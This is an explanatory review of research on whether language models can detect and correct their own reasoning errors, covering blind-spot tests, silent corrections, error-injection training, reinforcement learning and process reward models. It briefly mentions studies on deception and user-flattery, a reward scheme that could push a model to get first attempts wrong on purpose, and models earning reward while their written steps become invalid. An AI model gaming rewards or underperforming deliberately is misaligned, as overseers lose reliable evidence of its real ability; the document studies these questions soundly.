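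Training against a test doesn't always produce such narrow results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, such as deception and flattering users, while trying to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These improvements may have generalized more widely because the tests were more varied than Kutasov and colleagues' dilemmas, which all closely resembled one another.

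## Does sounding self-critical go with being able to correct errors?

A model can describe a good character without consistently acting on it, and it could likewise describe checking its work without consistently doing so. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often interrupt themselves with phrases such as "Wait, let me check that". Such a phrase may introduce a real check, or it may be a habit of style the model has picked up. Researchers have found models that write these phrases without really checking, as well as models that can find mistakes without writing them.

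### Correcting the user but not itself

A model that leaves a mistake in its own answer may be unable to recognize the mistake, or it may be able to but not try. To separate these explanations, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same mistake in either the user's message or the model's reply. In one version, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the model continues a reply that Tsui has already started with "The answer is 3." In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user at length but ends its own reply without correcting the mistake.

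For each model, Tsui measured how often it reached the right final answer in the two versions, and then calculated

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's reply / accuracy with the mistake in the user's message)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when a mistake is in the user's message, but only 28% when the same mistake is in its own reply. Its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. A model that did equally well in both versions would score zero.

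Fourteen open-weight, non-reasoning models had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Tsui also tried adding the word "Wait" after the mistake in the model's reply.

| Average accuracy | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Mistake in the model's reply, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Mistake in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

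The word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these mistakes. But it does suggest that there is a mistake, and in this test there always was one, so these figures don't measure how often the word would lead models to change right answers to wrong ones.

Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller blind spot, at 41.4%, but it appeared even on the trivial questions. There, the model recovered from 99.7% of the users' mistakes but only 42.7% of the same mistakes in its own reply.

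Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples developers use for fine-tuning. In several collections of these examples, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm". The median example contained none in the ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two collections that reasoning models had generated, partly because reasoning models write much longer examples. Still, polished answers, like finished research papers, leave out mistakes and their corrections, so training on them gives a model very few examples of a writer retracting the previous sentence.

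If this explanation is right, training on text with corrections should shrink the blind spot, and in Tsui's fine-tuning experiment it did. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. A negative blind spot means that a model corrected mistakes in its own replies more often than mistakes from other sources. Adding the word "Wait" raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost as high as the corresponding reasoning model's 90.8%.

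Tsui also took two small models and subtracted each one's average internal activity in one version of the test from its average in the other. This gives a direction that represents whose mistake it is. Tsui then pushed the activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, towards the "user's mistake" end while the model was processing a mistake in its own reply. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 1.9% to 31.4%, compared with 2.8% for an equally strong push in a random direction. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity along this direction, so it seems to prompt corrections in some other way.

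### Corrections that models don't mention

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They planted a false claim in a model's private reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or a note in the model's memory. They scored the replies differently, counting only those that explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

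On one set of logic puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B never did this when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, but did it 93% of the time when the claim also came from the user. Ten of the 12 combinations of model and task showed a significant improvement from at least one outside source. These figures exaggerate how often the problem occurs, because the researchers kept only problems on which the model had failed to point out the claim without being asked to check. They also used just 30 problems per combination.

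Encouraging self-doubt did not help Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, identify the false claim. It did so 17% of the time after a plain request to check its reasoning, but only 3% of the time when the request warned that its previous thoughts might contain errors. The model usually recalculated the answer correctly without mentioning the mistake. When the researchers scored final answers instead of explicit corrections, moving the claim made no significant difference.

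So counting explicit corrections can miss a lot of error correction. But the source of a claim sometimes affects the answer. In another of Chen, Su and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning and at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from outside.

Reasoning models can also correct mistakes silently, without mentioning them. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted a wrong sum at the start of a model's reasoning on school mathematics problems. In one case, the line "3 + 4 = 6" led the model's reasoning to $20, but its final answer was the correct $18. Three versions of DeepSeek-R1 corrected the mistake silently on 55% to 78% of the problems and explicitly on fewer than 6%. The models might have ignored their reasoning and solved the problem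 again in the final answer, so the researchers tested this by hiding the question, leaving only the faulty reasoning to work from. Silent corrections still occurred.

### Planted mistakes are easier to correct than real ones

The mistakes in these experiments are *planted errors*, even when they appear in the model's reply. Tsui also collected *own errors*, which are mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected. When Tsui showed these to the same models as if a user had written them, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%, depending on the model and the source of the problems.

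Phan and colleagues found a similar drop. Without planted errors, the models reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer on at most 1.9% of problems. This figure exaggerates the drop, because the models had few wrong conclusions to correct. The smallest version of DeepSeek-R1 reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of the school problems and corrected it on 1.9% of all the school problems, or about one in nine of its wrong conclusions. That is still far below its rate for planted errors.

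The most likely reason is that experimenters plant errors in problems that a model can usually solve, while models make their own errors mostly on problems that they can't. Tsui's blind spot therefore doesn't mean that a model could repair two-thirds of its real mistakes. The 4.3% to 10.8% is a lower bound on what these small models could have repaired, since a different prompt might have led them to repair more. Models' own errors also get harder to correct as the models improve. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes work by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models did, because the stronger models' remaining errors were deeper.

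### Self-criticism in pretrained models

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at the company Essential AI tested whether models learn to question their own reasoning during pretraining. Developers once believed that models learned this later, during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested 40 partly trained versions of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers publish copies from different stages of pretraining. They gave the models faulty reasoning followed by "Wait", on six sets of problems that included mathematics, code and trivia.

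The models corrected at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 combinations of model and problem set, and at least one of their own errors in 154. A model could correct a single error by luck, so the trend with pretraining computation is better evidence. Accuracy on problems with planted errors rose with the amount of computation used in pretraining, with an average correlation of 0.76.

As pretraining computation increased, models' self-critical wording about their own errors grew more steadily than their ability to correct them. On trivia questions, pretraining computation had a correlation of 0.73 with explicit self-criticism but only 0.09 with right answers. On school mathematics, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.26. The researchers had kept only questions that every version of a given size got wrong, which left little room for improvement. On one programming task, self-critical wording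 and right answers both rose with computation, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.69.

When the errors were planted, what a model wrote after "Wait" indicated how accurate it would be. If it acknowledged a mistake, it was about as accurate as when the prompt included an explicit statement that there was one. Otherwise, it was about as accurate as when the prompt contained no "Wait".

In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model, reconsidered its work unprompted in about 0.6% of its answers to mathematics problems. The figure rose to 18.6% when the researchers gave it the steps that a reasoning model had written just before stopping to reconsider. This is good evidence that the model had learned the wording of reconsideration in pretraining, but weaker evidence that it can correct errors. A model trained to continue text may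 simply be matching the style of the steps it was given, and the researchers measured how often the model reconsidered its work, not how often it corrected an error.

Neither study traced the behaviour to particular documents, so it remains unclear whether reviews and court opinions contributed anything.

### Checks that rarely change the answer

Reasoning models write a lot of self-criticism. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that steps in which models explicitly monitored or revised their own reasoning often made up a third or more of the total. These steps were not reliably more common on harder problems.

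Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often reasoning models change or correct their answers when they reflect. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight models and marked every point where a model reached a possible answer. They treated the text between one answer and the next as a reflection and compared the two answers. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

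Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found even less benefit in the "double-checks" that two reasoning models wrote after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1's checks corrected five answers, but in all five only the formatting had been wrong. QwQ's checks corrected no wrong answers and made three right answers wrong. Mostly, the models repeated their earlier reasoning without adding anything that could reveal a mistake.

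In a productive check, the model finds a contradiction, identifies its cause and changes its method. DeepSeek-R1 did this in a geometry problem after calculating a triangle's area as 81, although the problem gave part of the triangle an area of 288. It traced the mismatch to coordinates it had taken from the code for drawing the diagram, which used a different scale, and started again. The 2026 paper *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* similarly counts a change of strategy as an "aha" moment only if the change improves the model's performance on a problem that earlier versions of the model had failed.

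Chen, Wu and colleagues then tried to produce more checks of this kind. They took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct its first answer, cut the text off after that answer, and gave the model instructions and examples for finding the cause of an error and changing its approach. It corrected 43 of them. This suggests that models can correct many more errors than they do in their usual double-checks. However, all 62 answers were wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether the same instructions would turn right answers into wrong ones. The model might also have corrected some answers just by trying again.

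### Is a check that confirms a right answer wasted?

The share of reflections that correct something is a poor measure of how well a model checks its answers, because most of a good model's first answers are right and should be left alone. Kang and colleagues' category of unchanged answers also combines right answers that the model confirmed with wrong answers that it repeated.

Counting the wrong answers that the checks remove is a fairer test. Kang and colleagues found that reflections raised final accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model, and took up 17% to 48% of the text. They also tried stopping one model, Qwen3-8B, at its first answer.

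| Problems | Wrong when stopped at first answer | Wrong when allowed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (easier) | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| AIME 2025 (harder) | 35.0% | 29.2% |
| Average of five sets | 19.1% | 15.3% |

Letting Qwen3-8B continue past its first answer removed about a fifth of the wrong answers overall and more than half on the easier problems. A small trained model identified when Qwen3-8B had reached that first answer. If it sometimes did so too early, the benefit of continuing would look larger than it is. Even so, the checks clearly had some effect, though they helped least on the harder problems, where they were most needed.

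Reflection can also make a model's answers worse. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that, on questions of medium difficulty, asking a model to reflect helped when most of its candidate answers were wrong and often hurt when half or more were right. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports similarly mixed results in competition mathematics, where further rounds of reflection sometimes sharply improved a model's chance of success and sometimes made no difference or reduced it. A model that reflects by habit will therefore gain on hard questions and lose some of that gain on easy ones.

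The low correction rates in these studies may not apply to newer models. Chen, Wu and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on MiniMax-M2, a later reasoning model, and found that it monitored itself more effectively. Most of the other models studied are from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 solve far harder problems.

### Right answers after meaningless steps

If a model reaches its answers by following the steps it writes, a model trained on meaningless steps should do badly. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The researchers ran A\*, a standard program for finding short paths, and recorded each of its steps as text. A\* keeps a list of squares to explore and always picks the one for which the distance travelled from the start plus the estimated distance to the goal is lowest.

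They then trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models were given only the solutions, some were given the correct A\* steps before each solution, and some were given steps from a different maze. A program replayed the steps the models generated and checked whether they were valid.

| Training text | New mazes solved | Solved mazes with valid steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | |
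| Correct steps, then solution | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Steps from a different maze, then solution | 83.3% | 0% |

The irrelevant steps were as useful as the correct ones, and more useful on some unfamiliar kinds of maze. The researchers suggest that consistent steps matter more than correct ones, because swapping the steps in only some of the training examples made the models worse. Writing more text also gives a model more computation before it answers, which may partly explain why steps help at all.

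Reinforcement learning did not make the steps more meaningful. Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded models for correct solutions, and one model that had been trained on correct steps went from solving 56% of its mazes to 89%. But the share of its solved mazes with valid steps fell from 81% to 43%. A correct solution earned the reward whether or not the model had followed the procedure.

These were tiny models solving one kind of puzzle, and the steps recorded a search for a solution rather than a check for mistakes. But *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a related experiment with pretrained Llama and Qwen models. Fine-tuning them on question-answering examples with incorrect steps and correct answers worked better than using examples with correct steps.

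*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems whose steps a program could check. On problems like those in training, nearly every right answer came with valid steps. Invalid steps became more common as the problems grew longer, accompanying 0.5% of right answers to problems with 15 operations, 7.5% with 20 and 31.6% with 23. A right answer is therefore weakest as evidence of a sound method on unfamiliar problems, where an error-correction procedure would be most valuable.

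An error in the written steps doesn't always invalidate the argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that contained a reasoning error but ended with the right answer, and only two lacked a valid argument for it. In the others, the model had corrected the error or abandoned that line of reasoning, or the error did not affect the conclusion. One of the two failures was on a question about whether a mute on a violin's bridge would raise or lower a resonance frequency. The model answered "down" because the amplitude would decrease, but the frequency actually goes down because the mute adds mass.

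## Can a model learn to correct itself from written corrections, or must it practise on its own errors?

Developers have tried both. Some train a model on text in which a correction follows each mistake, hoping it will learn to correct its own mistakes. Others have the model attempt problems, look for mistakes in its attempts and earn a reward for reaching the right answer. In controlled experiments, practice mostly works better. Written corrections tend to teach a model to repair mistakes like those in the text, but the skill often doesn't carry over to the mistakes the model itself makes. Practice can fail too, and some of the best results come from written corrections followed by practice.

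### The two objectives

Let x be a problem, a a first attempt at it and c a corrected attempt. A model π with parameters θ gives each possible correction a probability, and E means an average. The two objectives are then

imitation: minimise −E[log π_θ(c | x, a)], where a and c come from the training text

use: maximise E[r(c)], where a and c come from the model itself

r(c) is 1 if the corrected attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. The imitation objective applies the usual prediction penalty to corrections, and doesn't depend on the mistakes the model would make. The second objective uses only those mistakes, which change as the model changes during training, while the mistakes in a fixed training text stay the same.

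The second objective also needs a source for r(c). The experiments in this section use mathematics, code, puzzles and short protein sequences because a program can check the answers. Nobody has a program that can do this for a referee's report or a court's ruling. The experiments therefore show how models can learn to correct themselves, but they don't directly test learning from reviews or case law.

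A model can learn to correct most mistakes of the kind found in its training text but few of its own. Suppose that 80% of the mistakes in the text are arithmetic slips and 20% are wrong formulas, and that after training the model corrects 90% of arithmetic slips but only 10% of wrong formulas. It then corrects 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of mistakes like those in the text. But the model is good at arithmetic, so only 10% of its own mistakes are slips and 90% are wrong formulas. It corrects only 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18% of these.

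### Putting mistakes into pretraining

Ordinary text rarely shows a mistake with its correction right after it, so Ye, Xu and colleagues generated their own text for *Physics of Language Models* (2024). A program wrote word problems about, for example, the number of backpacks in a school, and solved them step by step. The arithmetic was easy, so the difficulty was in choosing the order of the steps. Models usually went wrong by starting to calculate a quantity before working out the others it depended on.

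To imitate this mistake, the program sometimes began a step with the name of a quantity that could not yet be calculated, followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the right step. The researchers pretrained some models from scratch on these solutions and others on solutions without mistakes. All the models got the same amount of text, so the models trained on mistakes got fewer problems.

The table gives results for one version of the problems, in which the question comes before the facts. Training problems in this version needed at most 15 operations, and the hardest test problems needed 23. The average covers all versions and includes easier tests.

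| Training | Hardest problems solved | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining without mistakes | 78.3% | 91.8% |
| Pretraining with a 5% chance of a mistake at each step | 78.8% | 93.3% |
| Pretraining with a 20% chance | 88.3% | 96.2% |
| Pretraining with a 50% chance | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| Pretraining without mistakes, then light fine-tuning on corrections | 59.4–78.3% | 85.2–92.9% |
| Pretraining without mistakes, then full training on corrections | 88.2–88.6% | 96.9% |

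A model can read many mistakes without learning to make them, because the probability of a mistake is divided among many wrong continuations. Suppose a step has two right continuations and eight wrong ones, and the text contains a wrong one half the time. Each right continuation has a probability of 25%, and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that chooses the most likely continuation will choose a right one. Models trained with a 20% chance of a mistake used the marker less than 0.3 times per problem on average.

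Ye and colleagues suggest that a model can often recognize a premature step only after it has named the quantity and turns to the calculation. A model trained on error-free text cannot go back at that point. To let such a model do so, they trained a small detector to identify mistakes from the model's internal activity, and had the model rewrite its last sentence whenever the detector detected one. On one set of 23-operation problems, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%, while pretraining on corrections raised it to about 95%.

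The paper concludes that correcting an error is a different skill from detecting it and trying again. However, its detector caught only about 60% of the model's own first mistakes, even though it was 99% accurate over all the quantities in a problem. A perfect detector improved the results considerably, so detection was still part of the problem.

Some of the benefit of the inserted mistakes may also be unrelated to correction. In another experiment, the program inserted a step that belonged later in the solution, without checking whether it was really premature. With a 10% chance of these fake mistakes, the average score was 95.5%, slightly better than with real ones (94.9%). Both kinds may teach a model not to skip steps, which would prevent mistakes as well as repair them. With a 50% chance, though, the average fell to 74.6% with fake mistakes and rose to 97.5% with real ones.

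The light fine-tuning in the table used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. It mostly failed to improve on error-free pretraining and often made the model worse. Ye and colleagues suspect that a model must change its internal calculation to find another route after a mistake, and that LoRA's adjustments are too small to teach this. Adjusting all the parameters worked, but took as much additional text as the original pretraining. The amount of training and the number of parameters that can change therefore seem to matter more than whether the model sees corrections from the start.

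### The same contrast in biological sequences

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, found a similar difference in models that identify peptides, or short proteins. A laboratory instrument breaks up a peptide and measures the masses of the pieces, and the model infers the amino acid sequence from those masses. None of the 20 amino acids can mark an error, so the researchers added a marker for that purpose. They inserted wrong amino acids into the training sequences, each followed by the marker and the correct amino acid.

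| Training | Human peptides identified completely | Sequences in which the model used the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 43.3% | 0% |
| Standard pretraining, then fine-tuning on corrections | 43.4% | 0% |
| Pretraining on corrections | 56.3% | 4.5% |

The last row overstates the advantage of pretraining, because that model's training data contained more mistakes than the fine-tuned model's, and some were harder to spot. A model pretrained with the same kind and share of mistakes as the fine-tuned one identified 49.4% of the peptides.

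Self-correction also can't account for most of the improvement. Only 12.7% of the best model's uses of the marker corrected an error. Another 67.8% repeated the same amino acid, and the rest changed it without correcting anything. If the model used the marker once in each sequence where it appeared, it corrected an error in about 0.6% of sequences, yet its score rose by 13 percentage points.

The researchers attribute part of the improvement to less memorization, since the inserted mistakes kept changing throughout training. This probably explains most of the improvement. The study is good evidence that pretraining can make a model use a correction marker when fine-tuning does not, but weak evidence that using the marker makes the model more accurate.

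The researchers also picked ten sequences in which the model had missed its own error and inserted the marker by hand at the right place. The model then corrected two of them, but marking the error did not help with the other eight.

### Inserted mistakes that closely match real ones

The obvious remedy for a mismatch is to insert more realistic mistakes, which works in driving. A program trained only on good driving has no examples of recovering from a bad position, so small errors build up until the car drifts towards the edge of its lane. Developers have fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the program to steer back.

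Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried the same approach with three small language models on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku. One in five training solutions contained one to four wrong steps, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. The training loss excluded the wrong steps, so the models were not trained to produce them.

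For multiplication, the researchers designed the artificial mistakes after studying real ones made by models. To check the match, they took 100 real mistakes per model and generated 10,000 artificial ones for the same step in each case. The exact wrong step appeared at least once in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. One appearance in 10,000 is weak evidence of a match, but for about 70% of the mistakes by Qwen2.5-Math, the chance of generating the exact wrong step was above 15%. Only wrongly carried digits could be that likely, so most of Qwen's real mistakes were apparently of a kind that training had covered heavily.

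The researchers cut solutions off just after the first mistake and had the trained models continue. The "real" mistakes came from a second version of each model, trained on the same kind of problems without inserted mistakes.

| Model and task | Measure | Inserted mistakes | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognized | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognized | 83% | 20% |
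| Qwen, multiplication | Recognized | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

The Sudoku result is the most dramatic, but the fall in Qwen's multiplication corrections from 99% to 40% is better evidence. The researchers measured how well the inserted mistakes matched real ones only for multiplication, where the inserted mistakes were realistic. In Sudoku, some of the real mistakes may have been of kinds unfamiliar to the model.

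Training on mistakes also did little for the models' overall accuracy, which rose by less than five points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for two models and not at all for the third.

Wu and colleagues added Sudoku to test whether models recognised so few of the real mistakes in multiplication because checking a product is as hard as computing it, as they first suspected. In Sudoku, a player can check a move by looking along the row and column, but finding a move takes a search. The models' recognition of real mistakes fell sharply in Sudoku as well.

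Their preferred explanation is that real mistakes depend on context in a way that inserted ones do not. Their training example includes the sum 9,872 + 86,380, which is 96,252, but carrying a digit wrongly gives 106,252. If an experimenter inserts 106,252 into the work of a model that would have got the sum right, the model can find the mistake by adding again. But if the model wrote 106,252 because it tends to carry wrongly with these digits, adding again will probably give the same wrong answer. The text is identical in both cases, so the difficulty would remain even if inserted mistakes matched real ones perfectly. Driving is different, because a car that is half a metre off centre needs much the same steering however it got there.

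The models behaved much as this explanation predicts. When a model flagged a mistake but failed to correct it, it almost always repeated the wrong step.

The training text may have made this more likely. It contained the error and the repair, with only an exclamation between them and no check that could have revealed the error. Retraction notices often omit such a check too. A model trained on such text can learn when to say that it made a mistake without learning how to find out whether it did. Wu and colleagues raise the possibility that richer corrections might work better. They tried using language models to write more natural mistakes, but the models often stated in the text that they were making one.

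They also suggest that their results help explain why reinforcement learning teaches self-correction so well. They did not run any reinforcement learning themselves, so that comparison has to come from other studies.

### Practising on the model's own attempts

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two approaches in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition mathematics problems, then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error. Before any additional training, this request lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

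The researchers trained the model to imitate either its own successful corrections or artificial pairs, each made of a wrong answer followed by a right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which the first answer was already right and the second was the same.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
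|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections and unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Artificial pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Artificial pairs and unchanged right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-stage reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Imitation mainly changed how often the model revised its answers. When trained only on successful corrections, it revised too much, because every example contained an error. When the researchers added right answers to the artificial pairs, it stopped changing its answers altogether. None of the four versions corrected many more wrong answers than the original model.

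The researchers also tracked one model during training on artificial pairs. It got steadily better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model, including attempts at new problems, but it got worse at correcting the first attempts it was now making itself.

Simply rewarding correct second attempts with reinforcement learning did not solve the problem. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow. A model can earn this reward by correcting a poor first attempt, or by making the best first attempt it can and repeating it. Both strategies work equally well on the training problems, and the model learned the second.

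Kumar and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, they rewarded the second attempt while penalizing any drift in the first attempt away from what the original model would have written. The model could improve only by correcting. In the second stage, they rewarded both attempts and added a bonus to the reward for the second:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 2, the second attempt earns these rewards:

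| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 |

In principle, this scoring could train a model to get its first attempt wrong, because a wrong attempt followed by a right one earns 3 in total, while two right attempts earn 2. That doesn't seem to have happened much in mathematics, where the accuracy of first attempts rose to 60.0%.

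After this training, the model's second attempts were 4.4 points more accurate than its first. It improved on the original model mostly by leaving right answers alone, as the share of wrong answers it corrected rose only from about one in ten to one in seven. Reinforcement learning on single attempts, with no practice in correcting, produced first attempts that were right 61.8% of the time. Practising correction raised the final score by only 2.6 points over that, and it required the model to write a second solution. The second solution was worthwhile at least in a further test, which used voting to choose among many solutions. With 32 solutions per problem, voting improved accuracy by 7.4 points when all were independent attempts and by 10.5 points when half were corrections.

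The improvement was larger in programming, which the researchers tested with an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. They also measured how well it repaired faulty programs that PaLM 2, another Google model, had written.

| Training | Repaired programs by PaLM 2 | Change in accuracy after revising its own programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | +3.0 points |
| Artificial pairs | 59.8% | −1.8 points |
| Two-stage reinforcement learning | 60.6% | +12.2 points |

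Imitation was almost as good as reinforcement learning for repairing another model's programs, but it did not help the model repair its own. The two columns use different collections of problems, and those in the first are closer to the training problems, which may explain part of the contrast. The second collection has only 164 problems, so a loss of 1.8 points is three programs, while the gain of 12.2 points is 20 and less likely to be due to chance.

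### Why 5,306 examples seemed to be enough

Tsui obtained an apparently contradictory result by lightly fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples with corrections. The model's blind spot, its tendency to correct a mistake in a user's message but not in its own reply, fell by 76%. The model also improved on mathematics problems, although over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics.

| Problems | Mistake in the model's reply: right answers before and after | Mistake in the user's message: right answers before and after |
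|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 13.6% → 61.9% | 79.7% → 67.8% |
| School mathematics | 1.9% → 36.3% | 65.2% → 55.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 2.0% → 23.2% | 18.1% → 29.5% |

The blind spot is a ratio, so part of the reduction on the first two sets came from the model getting worse at correcting users. But the model also got much better at correcting its own replies on all three sets.

But these mistakes were planted, and even the more natural ones in the harder problems came from other models' solutions. Tsui did not test the fine-tuned model on its own mistakes, so the result does not refute Wu and colleagues or Kumar and colleagues, whose models also got better at repairing mistakes they had not made themselves.

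Llama's earlier training may explain why light fine-tuning worked here but failed for Ye and colleagues. Their models' pretraining data contained no corrections, whereas Llama was pretrained on an enormous amount of ordinary text. In Essential AI's experiments, models acquired some ability to correct errors from pretraining on such text. Light fine-tuning may be enough to make a model use an ability it already has, but not to teach it a new one.

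The examples also differed from the bare corrections that Wu and colleagues used, because a reasoning model had written them and included its working and changes of direction. Such models typically learn to reason this way through reinforcement learning, so Tsui's model was imitating the results of another model's practice.

### Written corrections first, then practice

*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the combination directly, using models that corrected themselves much better in English than in Korean. Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.8% on a self-correction test in English and 34.7% on the Korean version.

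The researchers first applied reinforcement learning alone, rewarding right answers and a standard layout. They then tried it after a short round of tuning on up to 1,000 corrections written by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each solution started in English, moved to a mixture of English and Korean, and ended in Korean. The tuning changed only about 100 of the model's units that mattered most for processing Korean. To measure self-correction, the researchers chose 100 problems that a model had got wrong from each of two collections, gave its wrong solutions to the trained version, and counted how many it corrected.

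| Model and problems | Reinforcement learning alone | Written corrections, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 4% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, competition mathematics | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school mathematics | 7% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, competition mathematics | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | 29% | 68% |

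Practice alone did little, probably because the models so rarely corrected themselves in Korean that there was hardly anything to reward. The written corrections gave them something to practise. These corrections may have brought out an ability the models already had in English, since disabling 100 of the Korean-processing units in Llama's early layers cut its Korean self-correction score from 34.7% to 8.8%. Disabling 100 random units made almost no difference.

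The tuning method also mattered. The researchers tuned models on the same written corrections with several other methods, including LoRA. After reinforcement learning, these models still had trouble correcting their own errors in competition mathematics.

The percentages in the table probably overstate the benefit, since every solution in the test was wrong and the models could not make a right answer worse. In ordinary use, accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 3.4 points with tuning alone and 2.7 to 8.7 points when reinforcement learning followed. The researchers explain Qwen3-8B's 4% by saying that it already solves most school problems without corrections, but that fits poorly with a test made up of problems the model had failed.

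Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) also began with written examples in *S2R*, but built them from the model's own errors. They sampled five answers to each training problem and joined up to three wrong answers and a final right one into a single solution, with a check after each attempt. They included more wrong answers for harder problems. The training penalty covered the checks and the final answer but, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment, skipped the wrong answers. They then trained the model further with reinforcement learning.

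The checks were the difficult part because existing models, when the researchers asked them to check an answer, tended to solve the problem again and compare the results. This fails whenever a model makes the same mistake twice, as with the wrongly carried digit. Ma and colleagues therefore also collected checks that tested an answer without solving the problem again. For example, a student can put the answer back into an equation and see whether the two sides are equal.

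Training on 3,111 of these examples, with reinforcement learning on 10,000 further problems, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on 500 competition problems from 51.0% to 81.6%. Reinforcement learning often improves first attempts too, so this gain doesn't measure self-correction. The researchers also trained the same model to imitate a similar number of long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger reasoning model, and it scored 80.2%, a difference of seven problems. Copying a stronger model that already checks its work was almost as good as practice for getting the right answer in mathematics.

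## Does supervising the steps of reasoning teach checking that carries over to other fields?

Most of the reinforcement learning described so far uses *outcome supervision*, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer whether or not its reasoning is sound. *Process supervision* gives feedback on each step. It seems like a better way to teach checking because it shows the model which step was wrong.

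### How a process reward model works

A *process reward model* is a language model that developers have trained to score each step of a solution, usually from 0 to 1. Suppose that 16 of the 64 guests at a dinner are vegetarian, and someone asks a model what percentage that is. A process reward model might score the solution like this:

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| The fraction is 16/64. | 0.98 |
| Cross out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom, which leaves 1/4. | 0.05 |
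| 1/4 is 25%, so the answer is 25%. | 0.90 |

The answer is right, but the second step is nonsense. The same trick would turn 26/63 into 2/3. An *outcome reward model* is trained on whether final answers are right, so its training data would label this solution as good.

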